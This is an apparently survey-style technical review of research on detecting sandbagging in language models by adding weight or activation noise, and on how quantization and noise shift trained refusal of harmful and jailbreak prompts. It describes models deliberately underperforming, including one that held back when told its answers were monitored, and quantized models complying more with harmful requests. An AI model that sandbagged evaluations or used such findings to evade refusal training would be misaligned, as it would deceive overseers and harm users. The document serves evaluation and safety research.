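It is less clear whether noise overcame anything deeply rooted. Tice and colleagues pre-filled the steps in which the model opens the files, so that it would always read the note. They also found the behavior brittle, since Mistral Large returned to full performance when they removed a phrase about its answers being monitored from the system prompt. Noise may only have weakened the effect of one paragraph in a long prompt. That is useful to an evaluator, but it is little evidence about whether noise could undo a goal or habit trained into the weights.

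### What the improvement ratio measures

The improvement ratio compares the best of about 500 scores with one starting score. Some of the 500 will beat the starting score by luck even if noise has no effect on average. The control ratios, between 1.00 and 1.14, are weak evidence that luck contributes little, because they come from models that start with high scores and have little room to rise. Mistral Large's control ratio of 1.075 matches a rise from 93% to 100%, the highest possible score. The controls don't show what ratio an honest model would have if it started low.

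When a model starts with a low score, luck alone can produce a large improvement ratio. Suppose a locked model solves 2 out of 100 mathematics problems, and each noised copy has the same 2% chance of solving each problem. The luckiest of 500 copies would solve seven or eight, nearly 4 times the locked model's score, without any recovered ability. Real copies share most of their weights and tend to solve the same problems, so luck would usually raise the best score by less. Even so, the locked DeepSeek model's ratio of 5 is hard to interpret without its actual scores.

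The uncertainty on that ratio is also unclear. Tice and colleagues give a standard error of 1.67, which would imply a p-value of about 0.075, but they report 0.008. The reported p-value would fit if 1.67 were the standard deviation across the five repeated tests. The GSM8K results for the prompted Llama and Mistral models show the same pattern.

Multiple-choice scores can also rise without the model using its hidden knowledge. A model that deliberately picks wrong answers can score far below the 25% expected from guessing, so its score rises if noise merely makes it answer at random. The luckiest of 500 random guessers would reach about 38% on a 100-question test.

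Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.286 on the 100-question version of AI2 corresponds to a rise from 7% to an average best score of 72%. Even the luckiest guessing would explain less than half of that increase, so the rest must have come from knowledge already in the model. Llama-3.1-70B's ratio corresponds to a rise from 19% to 52%, also well beyond what guessing would explain.

Smaller ratios are ambiguous. Llama-3-8B's ratio of 1.45 on MMLU could mean a rise from 40% to 58%, which would require knowledge, or from 25% to 36%, which lucky guessing could produce. The second is realistic because the model was prompted to get three quarters of the answers wrong, the same share that guessing would get wrong.

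An additional experiment deals with this objection better than the main table does. Tice and colleagues told Llama-3-8B that at most x% of its AI2 answers should be correct, and tried ten values of x. The model's score followed the limit up to its normal level of about 75%. For every limit below 70%, adding noise improved performance by more than 10%. A score of 50% or 60% is already well above chance, so drifting toward random answers would have lowered it. The prompts differ only in one number, so prompt length can't be the cause either.

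The GSM8K prompts have a different flaw. For Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the sandbagging prompt includes an example that tells the model to submit 550 if it intends to answer 500. This is probably a typo, but a model that copied the example would turn correct solutions into wrong answers. Noise could then raise the score by making the model ignore the example. The honest prompt also asks for a different answer format, so the two conditions differ in more than the instruction to fail.

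A score far below chance is evidence of hidden ability even without noise. A model guessing at random would score 7% or less on 100 four-option questions about three times in a million. Unless many of its answers were in an invalid format, Phi-3-medium must have recognized correct answers to avoid them. In that case, noise confirms what the score without noise already showed. A more careful sandbagger would imitate a weaker model and score at or above chance.

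### A harder test with two 70-billion-parameter models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, ran such a test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They password-locked two copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, named Cedar and Oak, and trained Cedar to reproduce a weaker model's output probabilities rather than just give wrong answers. Like Tice and colleagues, they injected noise through LoRA adapters and divided the best score by the score without noise.

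They first confirmed that the method works on models prompted to underperform, where the ratio was typically about 2. On the locked models, the ratio averaged 1.094 for tasks on which they were sandbagging and 1.038 for other tasks. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the ratios vary so much from task to task that the two groups overlap heavily. Noise often raised the scores almost as much with the password in the prompt as without it.

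The ratios are small partly because the locks hid only part of the ability. The table shows the models' scores with and without the password, and the ratio that a full recovery would give. BIG-Bench Hard tests reasoning, GPQA Diamond tests science, and Intercode CTF is a set of hacking challenges.

| Model and task | Locked | With password | Ratio at full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard | 75% | 90% | 1.20 |
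| Cedar, GPQA Diamond | 37% | 45% | 1.22 |
| Cedar, Intercode CTF | 31% | 58% | 1.87 |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 1.63 |
| Oak, Intercode CTF | 28% | 41% | 1.46 |

On BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA Diamond, noise multiplied Cedar's score by up to 1.25. This is slightly more than the password achieved, so the best noised copies seem to have recovered the whole hidden ability. The result is therefore better than it looks when 1.094 is compared with 2. But the average full-recovery ratio in the table is about 1.48, so an average of 1.094 would mean that noise restored only about a fifth of what the locks had hidden. Part of that fifth must come from choosing the best copy.

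Taylor and colleagues also compared each model's ratio with its shortfall from the original Llama model on the same task. The two were strongly correlated (r = 0.74), and the slope was similar with and without the password. The researchers conclude that adding noise detects underperformance in general, not sandbagging specifically. For instance, it raised Oak's scores on BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA Diamond, where nobody had trained Oak to sandbag.

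Some of this correlation arises because the score without noise appears in both quantities. A model that happens to do badly in its baseline run will have both a larger shortfall and a larger ratio. A low starting score also leaves more room to improve. The main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact correlation, however, because noise also raised the scores of unlocked models.

Taylor and colleagues' tic-tac-toe result shows how hard a single case can be to interpret. Noise clearly improved Oak's play, and they cite this as a success on a task where Oak sandbags. Elsewhere they state that Oak sandbags only on Intercode CTF. If that second statement is correct, the tic-tac-toe improvement was a false alarm.

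Noise was also a weak way to recover these abilities compared with fine-tuning on a single correct example, which unlocked both models in full.

### Noise in the activations

Researchers can also add noise to a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input, while keeping the weights fixed. This did little to restore the mathematical ability of the DeepSeek model that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked. On 32 problems from the MATH benchmark, the noise brought no improvement when the model always chose its most likely next token. When the model sampled its answers at random, even the best of 100 noise vectors produced only a small gain.

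A small gain could still be useful if training could amplify it. The natural way to try this is to generate many solutions with noise added to the weights, keep the correct ones and fine-tune the model on them. But models trained this way did no better than models trained on solutions generated without noise.

The null result doesn't contradict the gains Tice and colleagues found on the same model. They changed weights throughout the model and tested it on GSM8K, which is easier than MATH. Harder problems also need longer solutions, which give noise more chances to cause an error, so fewer noise strengths break the lock but preserve the ability. This explanation fits experiments in which a Qwen model was told to do badly at arithmetic. Activation noise clearly helped when the model had to answer immediately, but only moderately when it could reason first.

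### What does the noise disrupt?

*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a project from an AI safety training course, is a small reproduction on GSM8K that shows most clearly what noise changes in a prompted model. It tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 350 problems, comparing a normal prompt with one that asked the model to be much worse at mathematics than usual, at five noise strengths and with ten random draws.

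With some of the noise draws, the sandbagging model returned to its normal accuracy. Most of the sandbagging consisted of skipping the step-by-step reasoning that the prompt asked for and answering immediately. Across noise levels and draws, accuracy was closely tied to how often the model did this. With the normal prompt, the model rarely skipped the reasoning at any noise level.

Noise therefore only had to make the model slightly less likely to start with the answer. The model then started reasoning, and its ordinary ability was enough to solve the problem. In a few cases the model reasoned but made a single mistake, such as having a monster feed every year instead of every hundred years. Noise would be much less likely to remove an error like that without causing others than to trigger reasoning.

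The project also found that some draws of noise made the sandbagging model perform worse at a low strength but better when scaled up. An evaluator who tried only one strength could miss the improvement.

Password-locked models are more relevant to trained suppression. Adding noise does not remove the weight update that suppressed the behavior, so the gains on the locked DeepSeek and Mistral models suggest that random error alone can revive it. This bears on the open question of whether rounding the weights of an unlearned model cancels the update or only adds enough error to mask its effect.

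Rounding errors are also roughly the same size as the added noise. With 4-bit bins about 0.001 wide, rounding produces errors with a standard deviation of about 0.0003, and up to four times that in the widest NF4 bins. Tice and colleagues got their best MMLU results with σ = 0.0004 for the prompted Mistral-7B and σ = 0.0012 for Llama-3-8B. For the locked Mistral model, they never went above a nominal 0.001. The locked DeepSeek model needed more noise, with its best result at 0.0052. Ordinary 4-bit rounding might therefore weaken some of these locks, although the bin widths come from a different model and the adapter noise has a different pattern from rounding error.

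Quantizing a model doesn't always stop it from sandbagging. Tice and colleagues tested a Llama-3.1-70B that was already quantized, and it still followed the instruction to fail, scoring 19% on AI2. They describe it as an 8-bit model, but the model card they cite is for a 4-bit AWQ version.

### Random changes also improve ordinary models

The test of Tice and colleagues relies on noise not improving honest models, but Gan and Isola (2026) found in *Neural Thickets* that it often does. They added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.005 to Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and measured the share of noised copies that did at least as well as the original. For the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, the share was 0% on GSM8K and 8% on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the shares were 64% and 60%.

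The training method RandOpt creates 5,000 copies of a model with random noise added to the weights, scores each copy on 200 training problems, and has the best 50 vote on the answers to new problems. On Countdown, RandOpt raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 10.8% to 63.6%, a ratio of 5.9. Only one ratio in the table from Tice and colleagues is higher. Much of the gain comes from voting, but the best single copy also improved substantially on the original model.

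RandOpt selects copies on one set of problems and tests them on another, so luck in the selection can't explain its gains. Tice and colleagues select the best noise and score it on the same questions. Their test would be more convincing if they selected the noise on half the questions and scored it on the other half.

Gan and Isola considered whether their models might have been sandbagging and concluded that they weren't. Their best evidence is OLMo 3 7B, a base model whose training data and methods are public and include nothing intended to suppress its abilities. RandOpt raised its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 31.3% to 59.3%. They add that small models improved too and that RandOpt beat majority voting over repeated answers from the original model.

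The argument from voting has not held up well. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the gains but got much better results from voting than Gan and Isola did. On Countdown with the instruction-tuned OLMo model, voting over ordinary random samples reached 92.1%, against 91.7% for the noised copies. Gan and Isola had reported 66.8% for voting. The evidence from the OLMo base model still stands, because it doesn't depend on this comparison.

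Much of the improvement is only in how answers are formatted. Gan and Isola report that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 86.7% on GSM8K with RandOpt. In 19.0% of all problems, the original model had found the right number but written it in a format that the strict checker rejected. In another 12.3%, it had given a wrong answer that RandOpt corrected. These figures imply that the original model scored about 56% with the strict checker, although the main results table puts it at 79.8%. Noise can therefore recover 19 points of ability hidden by a format problem, even when the model isn't sandbagging.

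Dufour and colleagues showed that the noise doesn't need to change the weights. They added a fixed random number to the logit of each token in the vocabulary, which biased each copy of the model slightly toward some words. As in RandOpt, they selected the best copies and combined their answers by vote. With 1,000 copies, this raised the instruction-tuned OLMo's score on MATH-500 from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for the same number of copies with noise in the weights. Noise in a single layer of the model also produced most of the gain on Countdown.

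They explain this with a first-order approximation. For small noise, the logits (the model's scores for each possible next token) change by roughly σJε, where σ is the noise strength, ε is the random draw, and J measures how sensitive each logit is to each weight. Small noise in the weights therefore acts like noise in these scores. The approximation predicted 90% of the cases in which noise changed the model's most likely next token at σ = 0.001, but only 47% at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006, so the effects of stronger noise are more complicated.

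A model prompted to sandbag may fail because it writes its answer before any reasoning. If so, a random shift in its word probabilities could be enough to make it reason first. Adding random numbers to the model's logits would test this. If its ability returned as often as it does with noise in the weights, the gains from weight noise would not be evidence of a fragile mechanism inside the network.

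A higher score can also come from favoring one answer. Dufour and colleagues tested a small Qwen model on classifying chemical reactions into ten types. Noised copies reached 24.9%, while voting over ordinary samples never exceeded 6.9%. But the noised copies chose the most common type for 76% of the reactions. The improvement ratio would suggest a hidden ability in chemistry, even though always choosing that type would have scored 31.9%.

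### How to read a higher score

If adding noise to a model's weights lets it solve many more problems that can't be solved by guessing, the model almost certainly had the ability already. Random noise contains no information about arithmetic, so the solutions must come from what the model had learned. This is the firmest conclusion these experiments support, and it holds whether the model had underperformed because of an instruction, a password lock or a misread format. Supporting it requires actual scores on new questions, compared with the best score possible by guessing, because a ratio alone isn't enough.

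Evaluators need other evidence to identify the cause of the shortfall. Noise that helps an ordinary model on one task tends to hurt it on others, according to Gan and Isola. If a single mechanism makes a model sandbag on many tasks, disrupting that mechanism should raise the scores on all of them. Evaluators could look for this pattern, though a model trained to underperform on only one task would not show it. The model's written reasoning can also help, as it did with Mistral Large, but only if it includes the reason for holding back.

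A flat or falling score after adding noise is not evidence that the model lacks an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked model solved mathematics problems when given the password, yet noise in its activations almost never unlocked it, possibly because random changes rarely affect whatever the suppression depends on. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) reversed most prompted and trained locks by resetting one direction in the activations at one layer, out of thousands of possible directions. Random noise spreads across all of them, so noise strong enough to change the one that matters may also damage the ability.

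## Do quantization and noise weaken trained refusal?

Rounding a chat model's weights or adding noise to them can make the model refuse less, refuse more, or show no measurable change. If refusal training is a thin layer over a model that could still comply, disturbing the weights should mostly raise compliance, but audits of quantized models give conflicting results. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports the best-controlled experiment, which compared three small models with their 4-bit copies. One copy continued harmful replies more often, one complied with fewer jailbreak prompts, and one showed no significant change.

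### What the audits found

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) applied four rounding methods to two chat models. AWQ and QUIK round weights one at a time, while QUIP# and AQLM replace small groups of weights with entries from a shared list. The researchers asked each version 1,067 questions that a chat model would probably decline, and another model judged whether the replies were safe. The table gives the percentage of safe replies.

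| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QUIP#, 4 bits | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| QUIP#, 2 bits | 84.3 | 70.1 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| Refusal disabled, full precision | 63.3 | not tested |

Nine of the ten quantized versions gave fewer safe replies than the original, but no method was consistently the best. At 4 bits, QUIK was the safest method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Deliberately removing Llama's ability to refuse (last row) lowered its score by 30 points, while the worst quantized Llama lost about 9. The researchers describe Mistral as having no dedicated safety training, so its losses may not reflect damage to trained refusal.

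Quantization can lower the share of safe replies by making more replies incoherent, as well as by making the model comply more. By five linguists' labels, 2-bit QUIP# lowered Llama's share of safe replies from 90.6% to 78.8%. Unsafe replies rose by 6.1 points. Replies that were gibberish or repeated text rose by 5.6 points and accounted for nearly half the drop.

Automatic scoring can count a broken model's irrelevant output as compliance with harmful requests. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) found that one 8-bit method broke Gemma-7B so badly that it answered everything with irrelevant text. Classifiers on two English benchmarks still recorded a 100% success rate for harmful requests to this model. The researchers left the broken model out of their later analysis.

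On the same two benchmarks, 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ changed the success rate by less than 3 points in each of the three models tested. The share of safe replies fell further in Korean and Arabic. With GPTQ, for example, Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe replies in Arabic fell from 31.9% to 15.3%. But invalid replies also lower that score, and the same quantized model's accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, so quantization probably damaged the model in general.

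Those multiple-choice questions come from SafetyBench, which tests whether a model recognizes unsafe behavior. It is a poor measure of refusal. In Kharinaev and colleagues' results, the original Llama and the copy with refusal disabled both average 73.9%.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, reports much larger effects. The audit covers 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Some are in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. GGUF files come at several precisions, and Q4_K_M is a 4-bit variety. These are the largest changes in refusal rate for some of the formats, as scored by a judge model:

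| Format | Largest change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8 bits) | 2.6 |
| Q4_K_M (4 bits) | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S (3 bits) | 8.2 |
| Q2_K (2 bits) | 16.4 |
| GPTQ (4 bits) | 51.4 |
| AWQ (4 bits) | 56.8 |

In seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ models, refusal fell by at least 12 points while the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved, so a developer who checked only quality would have approved them. When a second judge model relabeled 11,470 replies, its labels matched the first judge's on 90% of them, and all seven models still showed the same pattern.

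The most extreme results, however, may reflect more than rounding error. AWQ lowered Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate by 62 points on another of Kadadekar's measures, yet the model's answers on ordinary tasks became 8 points more similar to the reference answers. Rounding rarely improves a model that much. Kadadekar obtained the AWQ and GPTQ models through Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform with its own software, whereas GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp. A difference in software or prompt formatting could have contributed to the gap.

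*Q-resafe* (2025) reports that every quantization technique it tested reduced safety. Al Hakim and colleagues found small changes on English prompts, some of them improvements, so this isn't a general rule.

### Why the direction can vary

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama proposed in August 2026 that quantization shrinks a model's decision margins. A margin is the lead of the model's preferred option over the best alternative, measured here in log-probability. As *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) summarizes their study of 16 language models, the relation is roughly

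m′ ≈ c · m + b

where m is the margin before quantization, m′ is the same option's margin afterward, and c is usually below 1. If m′ is negative, the decision has flipped.

Suppose a perturbation changes a refusal margin m to cm + b, with c = 0.8 and b = −0.2. A margin of 3 drops to 2.2, so the model still refuses, but a margin of 0.2 drops to −0.04, so the model complies. Multiplying by a positive c can't change the margin's sign, so flips come from the offset b and from individual decisions whose new margins deviate from this line.

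The same arithmetic applies to a weakly held decision to comply, so rounding could make a model comply more or refuse more, depending on which decisions it holds weakly. Kaya adds that Wu and colleagues found effects that varied with the kind of decision, which would be another reason for audit results to differ.

### Kaya's paired tests

Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, mainly using 4-bit round-to-nearest quantization with a separate scale and offset for every 64 weights. The experiment had two settings. In the forced start, the model received one of 562 harmful requests and had to continue from the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which Kaya took from a copy with refusal disabled. In the free start, the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and began the reply itself.

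Each comparison used the same prompts before and after quantization, so counting the replies that changed in each direction shows whether quantization had a net effect. If it had no net effect, roughly as many replies should change from refusal to compliance as from compliance to refusal.

In the 8-bit control, rounding left the models' predictions on ordinary text almost unchanged, but only 8%, 35% and 7% of the forced-start replies were identical to the originals. A small difference in one early token can change the rest of a reply. The judge's label changed for between 3% and 10% of prompts, but these changes nearly canceled out, and no model's overall rate moved by more than 1.2 points. An auditor who finds a few replies that turned harmful after quantization may therefore not have found evidence of weakened refusal.

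The table gives the change in the compliance rate after 4-bit rounding, in percentage points, as scored by the judge.

| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

After 4-bit quantization, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of the forced-start prompts, up from 18.0% for the original model. Only the 4-bit model did so on 68 prompts, and only the original did on 33. Compliance with the same requests also rose when no tokens were inserted, from 1.6% to 4.3%, a small but statistically significant increase.

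Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. It complied with 54 prompts only at full precision and with 13 only at 4 bits. When Kaya began each reply to the same prompts with "Sure, here is", the drop in compliance almost disappeared, so the drop depends on Llama writing the opening itself.

The 4-bit Llama also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 9.5% for the original. The two versions refused plainly worded harmless requests about equally often. The first comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that the 4-bit model became more sensitive to the jailbreak style, not simply better at recognizing harm.

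The null result for Qwen3-4B is less certain than those labels make it look, and the model may have moved slightly toward compliance. Its 3.8-point increase in the free start isn't significant after correction for multiple tests. But its compliance rate also rose 3.8 points on a separate set of harmful requests, with a confidence interval that excludes zero, and its refusal rate on the harmless jailbreak-style requests fell 8.6 points.

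General loss of ability doesn't explain these results. Kaya measured this loss as the drop in probability that each quantized model assigned to the original model's replies to harmless prompts. At 4 bits, Llama lost the least ability of the three models but had the largest shift. MXFP4 damaged Qwen2.5-3B's predictions more than the default rounding did, yet left the forced-start rate almost unchanged.

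### The size of the error or its pattern?

A 4-bit model might behave differently because refusal is sensitive to any weight change of that size. In that case, random changes of the same size should push a given model in the same direction. Alternatively, the outcome might depend on which weights rounding raises and which it lowers. To separate these explanations, Kaya took the rounding error E, meaning the rounded weights minus the original weights W, and built several altered versions of it:

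- The mirror, W − E, changes every weight by the same amount as rounding but in the opposite direction. It tests whether reversing the error reverses the behavior.
- Three shuffled versions rearrange the errors within each group of 64 weights. Each group keeps the same set of errors, so these versions test whether it matters which weight receives which error.
- Three Gaussian versions replace the errors with random numbers, scaled to the same overall size in each row of a weight matrix. They keep the size of the disturbance but not its pattern.
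- Two scaled versions, W + ½E and W + 2E, keep the pattern and change the size.

Kaya also added the exact rounding error to the full-precision weights. The resulting model, W + E, reproduced both shifts, so the rounding error causes them, not the software that runs 4-bit models. The table gives the change in compliance for each version, in percentage points.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
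|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit model | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| W + E | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The random versions produce average shifts of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama, both close to zero. The real error produces much larger shifts, which grow almost in proportion to its scale. The mirror shifts both models in the opposite direction from the real error. Neither mirror result is significant by itself, but each differs clearly from the real error's result. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding error, not just its size.

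This is a problem for the simple prediction of the thin-layer claim. If refusal were fragile and compliance robust, moving the weights by E or by −E should weaken refusal in both cases. Half the difference between the two shifts measures the part that reverses with the error, and half their sum measures the part that doesn't:

reversing part = (s(E) − s(−E)) / 2

non-reversing part = (s(E) + s(−E)) / 2

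Here s(E) is the change in compliance from adding E to the weights. The two parts are +4.6 and +1.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B, and −7.0 and −3.3 points for Llama. If the thin-layer claim were right, the non-reversing part would be positive. Qwen's is positive but small, and Llama's is negative, although its confidence interval reaches zero.

Kaya's result doesn't show that rounding errors generally harm refusal more than random errors do. For Llama, one shuffled version lowered compliance by 7.3 points and one Gaussian version raised it by 6.5, and each change is distinguishable from zero. The changes across the six random versions have a standard deviation of about 5 points. The rounding error's effect is 9 points from their average, less than two standard deviations, so another random draw could plausibly have had as large an effect. For Qwen2.5-3B, the rounding error stands out more clearly,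 at nearly three standard deviations. Kaya's confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for having only six random draws.

The shuffled versions of Llama's error also average −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, while the Gaussian versions average +2.5. Shuffling preserves some properties that the Gaussian versions lose, including the average error in each group of 64 weights. One of these properties could cause part of the effect.

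Results from other 4-bit formats are consistent with the idea that the particular error matters. Q4_K_M, which barely changed refusal in Kadadekar's audit, didn't significantly change either model's compliance. AWQ raised Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start compliance by 4.8 points but had almost no effect on Llama in the free start. GPTQ lowered Llama's compliance by 5.2 points, and MXFP4 lowered it by 16.0, even though MXFP4's errors are almost unrelated to those of the default format.

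Kadadekar got a very different result in Llama 3.2 3B, where refusal of harmful requests fell by 23 points under AWQ and 21 under GPTQ. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, because Kadadekar used direct harmful requests and Kaya used jailbreaks. Files with the same format label can also contain different errors, depending on the sample text and software used to produce them, so knowing that a model is "4-bit" or "AWQ" isn't enough to predict whether it will still refuse.

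The size of Kaya's effects is less certain than their direction. For the forced start, Kaya labeled 400 pairs of replies without knowing which came from the 4-bit model. From these labels, Kaya estimated a shift of +19.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B (interval 6.0 to 33.4), three times the judge's estimate. The interval is wide partly because 25 of the labeled pairs represent 393 prompts on which the judge had rated both replies harmless. The judge missed many replies that began to comply but hit the 128-token limit before delivering much harmful content. When both replies ended before the limit, the judge's estimate of the shift was nearly the same as before, but there were only 33 such pairs.

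No human labeled the responses behind Llama's 10.3-point drop, though a second judge model found a drop of 7.2 points. Kaya chose this test after seeing a 14.5-point drop on a separate set of 200 prompts, then confirmed the drop on 400 new ones. All the models have 3 or 4 billion parameters, and each always generated its most likely next token, whereas deployed models usually sample. Kaya built the full set of altered errors only for the two cases that had shown a shift. The experiment shows that ordinary rounding can raise or lower refusal rates, but it didn't measure how often this happens in larger models.

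### Random noise and the safety basin

Studies of random noise have mostly measured average effects. In 2024, Peng and colleagues described a "safety basin", a region around a model's trained weights where random changes leave its average safety intact. According to Kaya, later studies found that noise erodes safety training. Shahani, Eskandari Miandoab and Scheutz (2025) added noise to the activations, and Liu and colleagues (2026) added it to the weights. Neither group matched the noise to the size of a quantization error.

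These findings are compatible if the noise that erodes refusal is strong enough to leave the basin. A standard approximation shows how this could happen. If Gaussian noise of strength σ changes the weights by σε, where the draws ε have variance 1, the compliance rate changes by roughly

s(σε) ≈ σ g·ε + ½σ² εᵀHε

where g holds the slope of the compliance rate with respect to each weight, and H describes how those slopes change as the weights move. The draws are as likely to be positive as negative, so the first term averages to zero. The second averages ½σ² times the sum of H's diagonal entries. Doubling the noise would therefore double the typical effect of the first term in a single draw but quadruple the average effect. Average safety could look flat near the trained weights and deteriorate further out.

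Noise can change refusal in individual copies of a model even when the average barely changes. Kaya's random versions of Llama's error had an average effect close to zero, but individual effects ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points. The sandbagging experiments kept the best score from many noised copies. Using that method to test refusal would make noise appear to increase compliance even if it lowered compliance just as often.

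Random noise also approximates rounding error imperfectly. Kaya, Razan and Shivam (2026) compared the two on the margin between refusing and complying at the first token of the reply. Real 4-bit error caused more flips than the noise model predicted, and the refusals that failed were those with the smallest margins in the original model.

Rounding activations can weaken refusal without any change to the weights. In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou rounded the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. They tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and found refusal could collapse abruptly as precision fell. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. Refusal failed before general ability, as the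 thin-layer claim predicts. Xu and colleagues attribute this pattern to where the rounding error falls, which they tie to whether the activation channels that carry refusal overlap with those that have unusually large values.

### Quantization designed to change refusal

Researchers can design the quantization step to affect refusal, although the rounding methods in these audits were not designed for that. Kaya notes that researchers have also built models that behave well at full precision and misbehave only once quantized. An audit of ordinary quantized models provides little evidence about that risk.

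In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) used quantization to restore refusal that fine-tuning had weakened. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on general instructions, replacing a tenth of the examples with harmful ones. The model then gave harmful answers to 44.2% of harmful test requests. Their 8-bit quantization procedure reduced this rate to 8.7%, while accuracy on the MMLU general-knowledge test fell only from 48.3% to 47.8%. The rate of harmful answers fell further in Gemma-2-9B, from 67.1% to 4.0%, and in Qwen2.5-7B, from 60.4% to 5.8%.

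The procedure starts with the original chat model, before the harmful fine-tuning. At each layer, Tan and colleagues train a linear classifier to distinguish the activations produced by harmful prompts from those produced by harmless ones. They then quantize the fine-tuned model with adjustable settings that rescale its activations and weights and clip extreme weights. They choose these settings layer by layer, using 150 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones. For harmless prompts, the loss is the squared difference between the layer's output before and after quantization, which keeps ordinary behavior stable. For harmful prompts, it is

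λ · log(1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the quantized activation, w and b define the classifier's boundary, and λ sets the weight of this term. The loss falls as the activation moves further onto the harmful side of the boundary. The quantized model should then separate harmful requests from harmless ones more sharply, as the original did.

This is very different from adding noise, because the classifiers contain information about what the original model treated as harmful. Some of the improvement could come from 8-bit rounding, though Kaya's 8-bit results make a large contribution unlikely. The paper is inconsistent about whether the fine-tuned comparison model was also quantized, so its headline numbers don't show whether rounding contributed.

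The balance between the two losses matters. When Tan and colleagues used only harmful prompts to choose the settings, the model gave very few harmful answers but became incoherent. Using 4 bits for both weights and activations lowered the harmful rate to 2.9%, but MMLU accuracy dropped to 28.4%, close to random guessing. Tan and colleagues don't count either result as a real gain in safety. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the harmful rate was 13.6% and MMLU accuracy was 45.4%, so the method works at lower precision when the model stays usable.

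*Q-realign* is consistent with a version of the thin-layer claim in which refusal is the hidden behavior. Harmful fine-tuning may have left much of the mechanism for refusing in place, so that a modest adjustment could reactivate it. But the procedure might instead have built refusal anew from the 150 harmful prompts and the classifiers. Applying it to a model that had never learned to refuse would help distinguish these explanations. Tan and colleagues measured only harmful answers and task accuracy, so they may have missed an increase in refusals of harmless requests, which occurred in Kaya's 4-bit Llama.

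*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a quantization step designed to preserve safety training. The step keeps the quantized model's token probabilities close to those of the chat model and pushes them away from those of the pretrained model, concentrating on the tokens where the two differ most. With weights and activations quantized to 4 bits this way, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1% on SafetyBench, compared with 57.5% for the best existing method and 62.6% before quantization. This gain is weak evidence about refusal, because disabling refusal barely changes SafetyBench scores. The method also did better than the alternatives on a more relevant measure, a jailbreak test on Qwen2-7B.

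## Is trained suppression a thin layer over intact computation?

Trained suppression is sometimes a thin layer over intact computation, but results from rounding and noise can't establish this alone. If a quantized model recites text it seemed to have forgotten, the information must already have been in its weights. Researchers who look inside suppressed models also tend to find much of the old computation in place. But rounding weakens newly learned facts and habits too, so suppression isn't the only kind of training that fails under it. And the clearest evidence of intact computation comes from small models and artificial tasks.

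### From revival to presence

The usual argument is that rounding and random noise contain no information about the forgotten material, so if a perturbed unlearned model produces more of that material than a retrained model does under the same perturbation, the information was still in the unlearned model's weights.

Information theory supports this step. Let F be the forgotten text, W′ the unlearned weights, and N the random numbers behind the noise (rounding needs none). The perturbed weights are then some function g(W′, N). If N is independent of both F and W′,

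I(F; g(W′, N)) ≤ I(F; W′)

where I(A; B), the mutual information, is the number of bits that B reveals about A. No calculation on the weights can add information about F that they lacked.

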